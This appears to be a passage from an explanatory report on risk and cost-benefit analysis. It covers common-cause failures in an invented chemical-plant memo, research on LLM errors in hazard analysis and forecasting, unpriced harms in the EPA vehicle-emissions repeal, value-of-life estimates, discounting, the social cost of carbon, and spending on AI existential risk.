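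### Long chains of required steps

Multiplication can also make a danger vanish when the list consists of things that have to go wrong, not safeguards that have to fail. Suppose an analyst names ten conditions for a dust explosion at a flour mill. Dust has to build up, a fan has to stop, a bearing has to overheat, and so on. If each has a probability of 50%, the product is less than 0.1%. But a mill that lets dust build up probably neglects its fans and bearings too. If the first condition has a probability of 50% and each later one has a probability of 90% given those before it, the result is

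0.5 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.19

or 19%, about 200 times higher.

The analyst chooses how many steps to divide an accident into. Each additional step lowers the product of the probabilities unless its own probability is 100%, so an analyst who uses enough steps can make almost any accident look negligible. Adding steps is harmless if every probability is conditional on the earlier steps, as they are in SaferAI's cyberattack models. A chain of steps also describes only one route to the accident, so the analyst has to add the probabilities of other routes.

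In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Multiplying a 50% chance for each stage gave him about a 2% chance of surviving all six. Trump's eventual nomination doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, but the stages were clearly related, because whatever carried a candidate through the first five would probably help with the sixth.

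When a good outcome requires every step to succeed, the same mistake exaggerates the risk of failure. A bridge repair that depends on ten deliveries, each with a 90% chance of arriving on time, has a 35% chance of staying on schedule if the deliveries are independent. If they all come from one supplier, the chance could be close to 90%. Opponents of a project can therefore make it look hopeless by multiplying the probabilities of many steps, the same method a company can use to make its plant look safe.

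### Dependence between uncertain estimates

Jackson and colleagues write that most current models of the risks from AI also assume that their parameters are independent, which is "rarely justified". For example, an AI that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at the others. Their paper draws on a workshop with 22 experts, and its authors include people who worked on SaferAI's models.

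The plant memo has this problem in a second form. If the three safeguards are of the same type, any error in the 5% estimate applies to all of them. Suppose the true rate is equally likely to be 2% or 8%. The average is still 5%, but the average of the cubes is

(0.02³ + 0.08³) / 2 = 0.00026

which is about twice 0.05³. The expected risk doubles even if the safeguards share no power supply, no crew and no design flaw, simply because the analyst is unsure about one number and uses it three times.

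Modelling every dependence can require many estimates. Five parameters form 10 pairs and ten parameters form 45, and each pair might need its own estimate. A Bayesian network is a diagram of what influences what, with a table of conditional probabilities for each event. It reduces the work by leaving out links that don't matter, but an event with three yes-or-no causes still needs eight probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024. Jackson and colleagues see this as a reason to use models with few parameters, and they warn that the extra estimates may be too uncertain to be worth including.

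Finance and insurance have other tools for modelling failures that depend on each other. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) applies two of them to a delivery business with three stages (forecasting demand, picking goods in a warehouse and delivering them). A Markov chain gives the probability of moving from one state to another, such as from a minor failure to a major one. A copula keeps the separate estimate for each stage and adds a formula for how the stages vary together. Analysts still have to choose the formula, and two that fit ordinary days equally well can give different estimates of how often all three stages fail at once. For a memo about three safeguards, a single β is probably the better choice, because readers can see it and argue about it.

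### How often LLMs make this mistake

No one appears to have measured how often LLM-written analyses multiply the probabilities of dependent failures as if they were independent. The plant memo is invented, so it is not evidence of how common the error is. But researchers have tested LLMs on several related tasks.

*Impact of Generative AI (Large Language Models) on the PRA model construction* (Rychkov, Picoco and Caleca, 2024) reports a small trial at the French power company EDF in which Microsoft's Copilot produced a fault tree for a system that needs two of its three components to work. The system fails when any two components fail, so the tree should include three pairs, but Copilot gave only two. If each component had an independent 5% chance of failing, omitting the third pair would make the system look about a third less likely to fail than it is.

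Copilot approved the faulty tree when asked to check it against the description, and found the error only after the researchers changed "two out of three components" to "any two out of three components". A footnote reports that newer models got all the examples right on the first attempt, so the mistake is mainly of historical interest. The corrected tree matters more here because it contains the three components but no event that could disable them together. The request hadn't mentioned such an event, and Rychkov and colleagues treated the tree as correct. A model could therefore pass this test every time and still make the mistake in the plant memo.

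*JFTA-Bench* (2026) tested models on using fault trees they were given to diagnose faults in a conversation with a user. Most of their errors were in planning what to do next, and only a few came from misreading the tree or its gates. This is some evidence that AND and OR logic is not the main difficulty.

*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the largest test of hazard analysis by LLMs, used 3,000 cases from real car-safety projects. In each case a car accelerates or drives when it shouldn't, and only the circumstances vary. Nine LLMs described the hazard, then rated how severe it was, how often the situation arises and how easily people could control the hazard. A table in the industry's safety standard converts the three ratings into an overall risk class.

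The models nearly always identified who was in danger. They did much worse at assigning the risk class, with a best score of 0.261 out of 1 on a measure that weights rare and common classes equally. Wu and colleagues describe the models' accounts of the hazards as plausible, but the best score for matching the engineers' chain of causes was 0.2 out of 1. Instructions to reason step by step raised the share of hazardous cases that the models wrongly put in the class with no special safety requirements from 14.9% to 41%. None of the cases required the models to assess two failures at once, so the results show that LLMs are weak at a related task but don't show whether they wrongly assume independence.

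Smaller studies have mixed results. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) collects several. In one, 64% of LLM answers about hazards contained something useful. In another, only 19–37% of the accident scenarios that four models wrote for process plants were valid. In a third, engineers had to correct about half of the unsafe actions that ChatGPT-4 listed. Shorthill and colleagues tried GPT models on a question closer to this section's topic, whether a nuclear plant's digital protection system has enough diversity to survive a common failure. Those were case studies, which can show that a tool is promising but not how often it makes mistakes.

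Siddique also argues that reviewers are less likely to notice a hazard that the AI left out. An engineer who receives a finished analysis spends most of their time checking what is in it, and may doubt a concern that the AI didn't raise. This is a theory based on research into automation, not on an experiment with safety engineers. If it is right, reviewers would be less likely to add a shared power supply to the analysis if an LLM had omitted it.

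**Joint probabilities.** The nearest thing to a direct measurement, now two years old, is *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which paired forecasting questions and asked LLMs for the probability of every combination, such as both events happening or only the first. The models did significantly worse on these than on single questions. For the best model, GPT-4o, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome was 0.130. Expert human forecasters hadn't answered the paired questions, so *ForecastBench* multiplied the experts' forecasts for the single questions as if the events were independent, which gave a score of 0.076.

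So in this test, forecasts that assumed independence were more accurate than the models' joint forecasts. Part of the gap must come from the experts' better forecasts of the single events. The result also depends on the questions, since many pairs of news events are close to independent, whereas three safeguards at one plant share a site, an owner and the weather. The test is probably weak evidence about current models, and newer results may not be available. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) lists 500 questions per round in the updated benchmark and doesn't mention combinations.

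More recent tests check whether forecasts obey the basic rules of probability. On the English items in *OptimismBench* (2026), two of five models sometimes rated two events together as likelier than one of them alone, but in at most 10% of cases. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, found larger problems in a forecaster that combined GPT-5.1 with news searches and answered each question separately. The probabilities that something will and won't happen should add up to 100%, but the system's totals were typically off by about 22 percentage points. A second model, trained to compare the answers and the reasoning behind them, cut the squared error by 89% and made the forecasts more accurate.

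None of these tests would catch the error in the plant memo. Its joint probability of 0.0125% is below 5%, as it should be, and within the bounds. Paleka and colleagues also check whether P(A) × P(B | A) equals P(A and B), but a model that wrongly gave 5% for the conditional probability would pass. The memo's numbers are consistent with one another, but the memo is wrong about how the equipment fails.

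LLMs may do better when someone else has worked out which events depend on which. *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization* (2025) gave LLMs the structure of real Bayesian networks and asked them to fill in the conditional probabilities. Adding the LLMs' estimates to the data improved the results, even when there was a lot of data. The person who requested the plant memo supplied no such structure and may not have known that it mattered.

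Researchers could easily test LLMs for this mistake by writing descriptions of plants whose safeguards share a power supply or a maintenance crew, mentioning the shared resource only in passing, and counting how many of the models' risk estimates account for it. Giving the same descriptions to engineers would show whether LLMs make the mistake more often than people do.

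## What gets a price and what is left out

With the common cause included, the plant memo's fourth safeguard still costs about twice its benefit, but that benefit includes only deaths avoided. A toxic release that kills 20 people would also injure others, force a town to evacuate and close the plant for months. The memo's total includes no value for avoiding these other harms.

### How an effect drops out

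Some effects are left out because they have no market price, such as nights disturbed by sirens. Others are left out because nobody has the data. Hospital records may show how many people were admitted after an earlier leak, but not how many coughed at home for a year. Trust in the plant's owner has no agreed unit of measurement. Some effects are also missing because no one asked about them. If a request mentions only deaths and equipment costs, the answer is likely to cover only those.

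An agency can also stop putting a price on an effect. In January 2026, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped assigning a dollar value to a statistical life, which it had valued at around $11.7 million, according to the New York Law Journal (2026).

Any effect without a dollar value counts as zero in the arithmetic, so an analyst can write a careful paragraph about evacuation without changing the net benefit. The Regulatory Review's *Managing Uncertainty in Benefit-Cost Analysis* cites a study of US education rules in which 82% of the official analyses reported benefits but only 4% gave them a dollar value. By comparison, 71% gave a dollar value for costs. Costs are often easier to price because someone will be billed for them, while many benefits are harms that don't happen.

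Leaving an effect unpriced doesn't always work against regulation. The same article quotes Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner, of the University of Chicago, who argue that agencies may be defending bad rules by appealing to unquantified benefits that no one has compared with the costs. An agency can then give the unpriced effect whatever weight it needs to justify the rule.

### The missing harm in the plant memo

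Suppose injuries, evacuation and closure add $300 million of harm per release. With 20 deaths at $10 million each, a release then costs $500 million instead of $200 million. If the three safeguards fail independently, the yearly benefit of the fourth is

0.95 × 0.00025 × $500 million ≈ $119,000

which is still tiny beside its $4 million cost. With a common cause (β = 0.1), the plant can expect about 0.0102 releases a year, and the benefit is

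0.95 × 0.0102 × $500 million ≈ $4.8 million

| Yearly benefit of the fourth safeguard | Deaths only | Deaths and other harm |
|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | $47,500 | $119,000 |
| β = 0.1, fourth safeguard separate | $1.9 million | $4.8 million |

Neither correction alone reverses the memo's advice, but together they do because their effects multiply. Accounting for the common cause raises the estimated benefit about 41-fold, and including the missing harm raises it another 2.5-fold, for a total of about 102-fold. That exceeds the memo's 84-fold gap between cost and benefit. A reviewer who tested only one correction at a time would conclude that the advice held.

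The new answer also depends on which options are included. If the company first separated the safeguards' power supplies, cutting β to 0.02, the fourth safeguard would be worth only about $1.1 million a year. The memo left out this option, and such an omission can matter as much as leaving out a harm.

The $300 million also needs checking, since an analyst can inflate a total by adding effects as easily as shrink it by leaving them out. If a rival makes the chemicals that the closed plant can't, it gains part of what the plant's owner loses. Heatley and Howell (2024), in *White-hat CBA hacking*, describe a less obvious way to inflate co-benefits, the good effects a project has besides its main purpose. In their example, a project costs 2 units and brings a main benefit of 1 and a co-benefit of 2, so it seems worth doing. But the same co-benefit is available elsewhere for 0.8, so it should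 count for only 0.8. That brings the project's total benefits to 1.8, less than its cost, and the best choice is to buy the co-benefit separately. At the plant, if better sirens and shelters would prevent most of the injuries for $500,000 a year, the fourth safeguard shouldn't be credited with much more than that for preventing them. This limit applies only when the co-benefit is available separately, so the cost of sirens doesn't limit the credit for keeping the plant open.

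### Should everything have a price?

The law scholar Laurence Tribe argued in *Trial by Mathematics* (1971) that factors people can measure crowd out those they can't. He was answering a proposal that jurors use Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in light of new evidence. Suppose a murder weapon carries a palm print that matches the defendant and one person in 1,000. A juror who was 25% sure of guilt before hearing about the print should now, by the formula, be

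0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.001) ≈ 99.7%

sure. The 0.001 covers only a coincidental match. An innocent defendant's print could also be on the knife because someone framed them, but no database records how often that happens, so the calculation leaves it out. If the chance of such an innocent explanation were 10%, the probability of guilt would be about 77%. Tribe expected jurors to give the precise figure more weight than doubts they couldn't put into numbers.

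In *Priceless* (2004), the economist Frank Ackerman and the law professor Lisa Heinzerling went further and argued that putting prices on health and nature made matters worse. The prices come from what people pay or accept as shoppers and workers, which depends on their income and may differ from what they want the law to protect as citizens. A total also doesn't show who suffers the harm. One of their examples is a study, commissioned by the tobacco company Philip Morris, which found that smoking saved the Czech government money, partly because smokers died before they could draw their pensions. That example is weaker than it looks, because the study's fault was that it put no price on the smokers' lost years, which a full cost-benefit analysis would have counted.

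Their historical argument is better. With Rachel Massey, they looked back at three decisions that few people now regret: taking lead out of petrol, keeping dams out of the Grand Canyon and limiting workers' exposure to vinyl chloride, which causes cancer. They argued that all three would probably have failed a cost-benefit analysis at the time, largely because no one could yet quantify the benefits.

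James Goodwin, of the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, makes a similar case in *The Progressive Case Against Cost-Benefit Analysis*. An analyst multiplies a price per childhood asthma attack by the number of attacks and compares the result with the cost of cleaner air, without consulting the children or their parents. Goodwin wants agencies to instead follow the standards Congress wrote into law, many of which require the protection available technology can deliver.

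Defenders such as Cass Sunstein, a law professor who ran the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs under President Obama, reply that refusing to name a price only hides the trade-off. A regulator who requires the fourth safeguard spends $4 million a year and, on the memo's original numbers, prevents 0.00475 deaths a year, which is about $842 million per death avoided, whether or not anyone writes it down. Including the common cause lowers the figure to about $21 million. The difference matters to anyone who could spend the money on ambulances or road crossings instead. Sunstein also argues that people overreact to vivid dangers and overlook side effects, and that using numbers can correct for this.

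Goodwin's own complaints partly support Sunstein. He objects that the first Trump administration, in assessing a rule on mercury from power plants, wanted to leave out the large health benefit from the accompanying fall in fine-particle pollution. He is right that this would have distorted the result, but the distortion also shows how little an unpriced benefit counts once someone else has priced the costs. For a town council that already has a finished memo, Sunstein has the better argument, as long as effects that nobody can price aren't counted as zero in the total. Goodwin could answer that the whole procedure should be abandoned, but that doesn't help the council.

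### Break-even analysis

Sunstein and others recommend break-even analysis for such effects. It means finding how large an unmeasured effect would have to be to reverse the conclusion. Let C be the yearly cost of the fourth safeguard, e the share of releases it stops, f the number of releases a year without it, and D the harm per release that already has a price. The safeguard is worth its cost if the unpriced harm per release is at least

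H = C / (e × f) − D

With independent failures this is, in millions of dollars,

4 / (0.95 × 0.00025) − 200 ≈ 16,600

and with the common cause

4 / (0.95 × 0.0102) − 200 ≈ 213

On the memo's assumptions, injuries, evacuation and closure would have to cost more than $16 billion per release, which is hard to believe of an accident that kills 20 people. If the safeguards share a weakness, they would only have to cost a little over $210 million. An insurer or emergency planner could say with some confidence whether a release would cost that much, even if neither would defend an exact figure.

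The same method works for any uncertain number. In the earlier common-cause calculation, the fourth safeguard was worth buying only if β exceeded about 0.21. With $500 million of harm per release, the threshold falls to about 0.08, below the 0.1 that engineers often start from.

The US Food and Drug Administration took this approach in 2015 for a rule requiring food companies to prevent contamination. The Regulatory Review explains that outbreaks are too sporadic to predict how many the rule would stop, so the agency calculated how effective the rule had to be to justify its costs.

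Break-even analysis leaves readers to judge whether the threshold is plausible, and a supporter can always say it is. It is also harder to use when both costs and benefits have been left out. If false alarms from the fourth safeguard cost $1 million a year in lost production, the threshold at β = 0.1 rises to about $317 million. This is above the $300 million estimate, so the advice reverses again.

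### The vehicle emissions dispute

Economists and officials have argued over the same questions in one of the largest deregulatory decisions in US history, with no sign that an LLM was involved. On 12 February 2026, EPA withdrew its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, along with all federal greenhouse gas standards for cars and trucks. EPA's *Fact Sheet* (2026) puts the savings at over $1.3 trillion from 2027 to 2055. About $1.1 trillion comes from cheaper vehicles and $200 billion from electric vehicle chargers that people won't need to buy.

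The fact sheet lists no costs of the repeal, so it counts only the costs of the old standards, just as Rinehart's estimate counts only the costs of AB 1018. McDonald (2026), in *EPA’s Misleading Claim of $1.3 Trillion in Deregulatory ‘Savings’*, notes that the figure includes none of the standards' benefits. The agency's full analysis did count some of them. The Regulatory Review's *EPA’s Repeal of the Endangerment Finding Will Cost Society* (2026) points out that the repeal also has almost $1.5 trillion in costs in that analysis, including higher bills for fuel, repairs and maintenance. This leaves a net loss of $180 billion, before counting any harm from climate change or air pollution.

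That loss comes from one of four scenarios in EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026). The scenario uses updated fuel-price forecasts, and the Niskanen Center's *EPA’s Deregulatory Claim Doesn’t Survive Its Own Cost-Benefit Analysis* explains that it counts fuel costs over a vehicle's whole life. The second scenario assumes cheaper oil. The other two repeat these scenarios but count fuel costs for only the first two and a half years. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026), the results range from the $180 billion loss to a $920 billion gain, and three of the four are gains. Assuming cheaper oil or counting fewer years of fuel costs was therefore enough on its own to turn the loss into a gain.

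Drivers may dislike something about a more efficient car, such as having to charge it. These drawbacks have no market price, so the two-and-a-half-year limit on fuel savings stands in for them. EPA argues that they cancel most of the savings. The argument is strong if buyers already take full account of fuel costs. Someone who knows a car will save $5,000 in fuel but won't pay $3,000 extra for it presumably sees drawbacks worth at least $2,000. If buyers underestimate fuel savings, their refusal is much weaker evidence of drawbacks.

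The evidence on how much buyers value fuel savings is in dispute. EPA's 2025 proposal cited a study by Leard, Linn and Zhou as showing that buyers value these savings at close to their full worth. Leard, Linn and Zhou replied, in a public comment from the research institute Resources for the Future (2025), that their preferred estimate was only 54%. At that rate, the average buyer would pay $54 more for a car that saved $100 in fuel over its life and was otherwise identical.

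In August 2026 a dozen economists published *Correcting the Logic Behind the 2026 US Vehicle Emissions Standard Rollback* in *Science*. They argue that the contradictory official analyses of recent decades come from "selective assumptions" rather than new evidence. The Associated Press reported in AgriNews' *Trump administration relied on flawed logic to justify scrapping vehicle emission rules* (2026) that correcting EPA's errors lowers the rollback's estimated benefit by about $1.5 trillion and leaves a net loss of $670 billion. EPA had counted only 23 cents of every dollar buyers save on fuel, which is one of the errors corrected. Other corrections concern how much efficiency improvements add to vehicle prices and how fuel prices affect how far people drive. The economists also fault the Biden administration's EPA for its assumptions about how long fuel savings take to repay a higher purchase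 price.

**Climate damage.** Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* (2026) estimates a similar total loss, $710 billion, using a separate model that covers only light-duty vehicles.

| Effect of repeal, 2026–2050 | Present value |
|---|---|
| Consumers, before fuel costs | +$717 billion |
| Extra fuel costs | −$887 billion |
| Manufacturers' profits | +$864 billion |
| Climate damage | −$1.4 trillion |
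| Total | about −$710 billion |

The model directly estimates the drawbacks of unwanted vehicles at $114 billion, whereas EPA's shortcut implies $665 billion. But in this analysis, whether repeal produces a net gain depends on the price of carbon. If climate damage is left out, repeal brings a net gain of almost $700 billion, because manufacturers gain $864 billion while consumers lose $170 billion. Repeal breaks even if the damage is about half of what the institute assumed.

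The *Science* result appears different. The Associated Press attributes the $1.5 trillion correction to fuel savings, technology and mileage, and reports the missing environmental benefits as a further complaint. Antonio Bento, one of the economists, said the case for repeal fails "even setting aside the environmental debate". If so, the two reanalyses disagree about whether repeal would have a net benefit if there were no climate change, and their similar totals are not independent confirmation of each other.

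EPA told the Associated Press that it stands by its analysis, which it said used established models and updated assumptions about fuel prices and demand for electric vehicles. Resources for the Future agrees that updating fuel prices and subsidies was standard practice. EPA's legal case doesn't depend on these numbers, because its main argument is that the Clean Air Act gives it no authority to set such standards.

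EPA gave two reasons for not pricing environmental harm. It argued that US vehicle standards have no material effect on global climate change. For fine particles and ozone, it cited uncertainty and said it needed confidence in such estimates before using them, according to the Congressional Research Service. In 2024, when EPA priced both kinds of harm, it found net benefits of about $2.3 trillion from the standards it has now repealed. A November instalment of *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimates that repealing the light-duty standards and separate rules for power plants will add about $780 billion of harm from air pollution.

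The Buckeye Institute's *Public Comment on Repeal of the 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2025) proposes leaving out small climate effects on the principle that a rule should have to show detectable results before it imposes costs. This test would keep speculative benefits out of the total, but it would also exclude real ones. Many policies whose effects are each too small to detect can add up to a large change in temperature. The test would also reject most protection against rare disasters, because a safeguard that prevents one release a century will probably have no detectable result for decades, even if it is well worth its cost. When benefits are uncertain, it is better to report a wide range than to enter zero, especially for pollutants known to kill people.

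### What an LLM is likely to omit

LLMs learn partly from policy analyses that put a monetary value on costs more often than on benefits. An AI agent that searches for monetary values will find published figures for deaths and tonnes of carbon, but probably none for a two-week evacuation of a particular town. A one-sentence request also leaves out information that the analysis needs.

Omitting a harm entirely may be a smaller problem than mentioning it but leaving it out of the total. A current model asked to list the harms of a toxic release would very probably mention injuries and evacuation, but it may well fail to include them in the total. The models that Zhang and Coston tested similarly often described a problem that their code didn't fix. A memo could likewise end with a thoughtful paragraph about evacuation and still leave it out of the total.

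Asking a model to include effects it might omit probably helps more when the request is specific. Nesta's agent and Zhang and Coston's models both did far better when the prompt described the problem than when it did not. Both experiments involved data and prediction code, so they are only indirect evidence about lists of costs and benefits. If the same pattern holds for those lists, "include evacuation and closure" will work better than "include all important effects", but the requester has to think of evacuation and closure first.

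A model told to leave nothing out can also put a price on everything. It might well have produced the $300 million for injuries, evacuation and closure without looking anything up. That guess is probably closer to the truth than zero, but in a table it would look as reliable as the $4 million the company got from a supplier's quote.

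## The value of a life and other value judgments

The plant memo's figure of $10 million per life is better supported than its $300 million for injuries, evacuation and closure, because US agencies have used similar figures per life for years. But it measures something narrower than it appears to. A model that copies the figure from an official document also copies an agency's judgments about whose deaths count and how much.

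### How economists estimate it

Most estimates come from wages. Economists compare jobs that are alike except for their danger and see how much more the dangerous ones pay. If workers receive an extra $1,000 a year for an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of dying that year, then

VSL = extra pay / extra risk = $1,000 / 0.0001 = $10 million

Other estimates come from surveys that ask people what they would pay for a small reduction in risk. Both methods have weaknesses. The wage method assumes that workers know the risks and could have taken a safer job, and survey respondents don't have to pay what they say they would.

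EPA's guidelines for economic analysis (2024), written before the agency stopped pricing lives, combine 26 estimates of the value of a statistical life, 21 based on wages and five on surveys. They average $10.7 million in 2022 dollars but range from $1.34 million to $30.23 million. The studies date from 1974 to 1991, and EPA concedes that they may reflect outdated preferences about risk and income. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) comes with a table of values for each year, adjusted for prices and incomes. The value for 2025 is $14.2 million, up from $9.1 million for 2012, so a model that draws on an old document could easily use a figure a third too low.

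Whether the choice of estimate changes the conclusion depends on the memo's other assumptions. If the plant's safeguards fail independently, the fourth one is worth its cost only if a life is valued above $842 million, far more than any of EPA's 26 estimates. If some failures share a common cause (β = 0.1), the threshold drops to about $21 million, and three of the estimates exceed it. Also including $300 million of other harm per release lowers the threshold to $5.7 million, and 20 of the estimates exceed it.

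### A price for small risks

Because the value of a statistical life (VSL) is estimated from small risks, it doesn't measure what anyone would pay to avoid certain death. A worker who accepts $1,000 for a 1-in-10,000 risk of death would not agree to be killed for $10 million, and few people could raise $10 million to save their own lives. Rescuers don't stop digging for a trapped miner when the cost reaches the official VSL, and hardly anyone thinks they should.

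The plant memo uses the value of a statistical life (VSL) properly, because a release might kill any 20 of the plant's many neighbours and each of them faces a small risk. The same model would misuse the VSL if it advised against rescuing 20 known workers from a leaking building because the rescue would cost more than $200 million.

The risks should also resemble those economists studied. A roofer chose a dangerous job and could die today, whereas someone living near a chemical plant may have had no choice and may die of cancer decades after exposure. EPA's guidelines say that choice and control affect how much people value safety, but that researchers disagree on the direction and size of the effect. The agency therefore applies the same number to both kinds of risk.

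### Children, older people and income

Agencies usually give every death the same value, but in April 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission issued guidance that valued a child's life at about $26 million, twice an adult's. In *New CPSC Guidance Will Double the Value We Place on Saving Children's Lives*, Commissioner Trumka told industry opponents of the change that "your values are not my values".

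The commission withdrew the guidance in February 2026. In its Federal Register notice (2026), it objected that the evidence came from only four surveys, including some of parents in Milan and Orlando. The surveys concerned deaths from illness, whereas the commission regulates dangerous products. Under the guidance, the value of a person's life would also have halved on their eighteenth birthday. These are good reasons to doubt that parents would pay exactly twice as much to protect a child. But they don't answer Trumka, whose claim was about what the government ought to protect, and no survey of parents can settle that. The notice does suggest a more open way to act on such a view, by giving children's safety priority as a matter of policy and leaving the cost-benefit figures unchanged.

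Placing a lower value on older people's lives has proved even harder to defend politically. EPA applied a "senior discount" to people over 65 in a 2003 analysis of air pollution. Agencies avoided the practice after the outcry.

Counting years of life instead of lives has a similar effect. Analysts usually divide the VSL by the average number of years a person has left. If the VSL is $10 million and the average is 40 years, each year is worth $250,000 without discounting. The deaths of the plant's 20 victims would then count as a loss of $40 million if they were nursing home residents with eight years left each, or $350 million if they were schoolchildren with 70 years left each. The memo's figure is $200 million in both cases.

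EPA recommends against using life-years at present, because the method assumes that each year has the same value. Some studies contradict this, variously finding that people's willingness to pay for safety peaks in middle age, rises with age or doesn't change. The 2003 version of Circular A-4, which is in force again, tells agencies to use the same VSL for every age. But according to the Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize "Statistical Lives" Expected to Be Saved By Regulations*, the circular also suggests reporting life-years, with a higher but unspecified value per year for older people.

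**Income.** Richer people pay more for safety, so an estimate based purely on willingness to pay would value a banker's life above a cleaner's. EPA's scientific advisers rejected this for people living at the same time but accepted it across time, so analysts may raise the VSL as the country gets richer. They use the formula

future VSL = present VSL × (future income / present income)^ε

where ε (unrelated to the ε in the tariff formula) is the percentage rise in the VSL for each 1% rise in income. EPA has used values of 0.08, 0.4 and 1. If incomes grow by half, the VSL rises by 3%, 18% or 50%.

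Analysts also use this formula to transfer a VSL from one country to another, and the results are harder to accept. With ε = 1, a death in a country where incomes are a tenth of those in the United States is valued at $1 million. That figure is a poor measure of how much the death should matter to an American company deciding where to build a dangerous plant, though it may be a fair estimate of what people in that country can afford to spend on their own safety.

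### How much the future counts

Discounting made no difference to the plant memo, but it can decide the result when harms occur far in the future. At $10 million per life, preventing a death a century from now has a present value of about $1.4 million at a 2% rate, $520,000 at 3% and $11,500 at 7%. At 7%, a policy would have to prevent about 870 deaths a century from now to match the value of preventing one today.

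Part of the case for discounting is factual. Money invested now grows, and people in the future will probably be richer, so an extra dollar will matter less to them. Economists often express the rate as

r = ρ + θg

where g is the growth of consumption per person, θ is how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer, and ρ is how much less people's welfare counts simply because it comes later. Only g is a forecast that evidence could confirm. With growth of 1.5%, an analyst who sets ρ at zero and θ at 1 gets a rate of 1.5%, and one who sets them at 1% and 2 gets 4%. Over a century, the first analyst gives the same harm 11 times as much weight as the second. Market interest rates help with effects a few years away, but no market trades between people alive now and people born in 2120. The Congressional Research Service (2021) found no consensus on the right rate for climate damage.

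Official discount rates have changed with the government. According to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, the 2023 revision of Circular A-4 lowered the default rate from 3% to 2%, falling to 1.1% for the most distant effects, and dropped the alternative rate of 7%. The return to the 2003 version restored the 3% and 7% rates.

The effect of discounting also depends on whether the VSL rises with income. If both grow by 1.5% a year, a 3% discount rate reduces the value of preventing future deaths by only about 1.5% a year. A memo that discounts future deaths but keeps the VSL at today's $10 million uses the full 3% reduction, probably with no mention of that assumption.

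### The social cost of carbon

The social cost of carbon is the long-term damage, in dollars, from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. US agencies multiply it by the tons a rule would prevent, just as they multiply the VSL by the deaths a rule would prevent. It is also the best-documented case of value judgments changing an official figure.

The first Trump administration kept the economic models that the Obama administration had used to estimate the social cost of carbon, but changed two assumptions. It counted only damage inside the United States, and it used discount rates of 3% and 7% instead of 2.5%, 3% and 5%. *Social Cost of Carbon* (2020), from Congress's audit office, the GAO, gives both administrations' estimates at a 3% rate in 2018 dollars. For emissions in 2020, the estimate fell from about $50 a ton, the central estimate under Obama, to $7. Because both figures use the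 same discount rate, the whole drop comes from leaving out damage abroad.

The higher discount rate accounted for the rest of the drop. In EPA's analysis of repealing the Clean Power Plan, a set of limits on power plant emissions, the figure fell from $45 to as little as $1 a ton, according to the Office of Senator Whitehouse (2020). A rule that cut emissions by 100 million tons at a cost of $2 billion would have benefits of $5 billion at $50 a ton, $700 million at $7 and $100 million at $1.

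Serious people disagree about whether a regulator should count damage abroad. The argument for excluding it is that an American regulator answers to Americans, who pay for the rule. But if every country counted only the damage at home, each would ignore most of the harm it caused, and all would be worse off. Damage abroad can also harm Americans through trade, migration and war, so the domestic share is hard to separate.

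The Biden administration later raised the social cost of carbon to $190 per ton. *Market Failures*, a student commentary from Temple Law School, compares this with the Trump range of $1–7 and concludes that cost-benefit analysis can't restrain officials on such questions and only disguises their values as technical parameters. That criticism fits the fall from about $51 (the Obama figure in more recent dollars), but it fits the rise less well, because the rise came partly from a lower discount rate and partly from newer models of the climate and its damage.

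The commentary recommends that governments choose a limit on emissions and then find the cheapest way to meet it. France and the United Kingdom price carbon roughly this way. Someone still has to choose the limit, but voters can understand an argument about a temperature target more easily than one about a discount rate.

The second Trump administration has largely stopped using the social cost of carbon. *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (Clark, 2025) tells agencies to limit their analysis of greenhouse gases to what the law requires. Clark expects that the cases needing a dollar figure "will be few to none", as Argus Media reported. But all the old figures are still online. An LLM that searches for the cost of a ton of carbon can find $1, $7, $51 and $190, each in a government document or a reliable account of one. When it picks a figure, it also picks a discount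 rate and whether to count harm to people outside the United States.

### From small risks to catastrophe

The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, applies the VSL to the possibility that AI kills everyone. If a life is worth $10 million, then avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth

0.01 × $10 million = $100,000

per person, which is more than the yearly US output of about $85,000 per person. For comparison, he notes that the United States gave up about 4% of a year's output during the Covid-19 pandemic, in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%, though he doesn't claim that this was the right amount.

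A 1% risk is about 100 times larger than the yearly job risks in the wage example, and a price per unit of risk can't hold at any scale, because people run out of money. Jones partly deals with this by spreading the spending over the years before the danger arrives, and by using a model in which each further dollar given up hurts more. His rule for the share of income s to spend on reducing the risk is

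s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life

The last term is $10 million divided by yearly consumption per person, or about 180. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. If effectiveness is a cautious 0.01 and the risk is 1%, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%.

Jones's full model gives a much higher answer. It assumes a single 1% risk in ten years' time, that spending could eliminate at most half of this risk, and that spending one entire year's output would eliminate a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year. Halving the value of life lowers this to 8.3%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn from wide ranges, and the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output.

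The best amount to spend depends heavily on effectiveness. It was zero in a third of the same simulations, and it is also zero if spending is five times less effective than in the main case. Nobody has measured how much risk a dollar of AI safety work removes. The $10 million figure is based on decades of wage data, however dated, while the 1% and the effectiveness of spending are judgments. Multiplying them by an official number doesn't make them more reliable. Jones makes a good case that large spending could be justified on ordinary assumptions, but not that 15.8% is about right.

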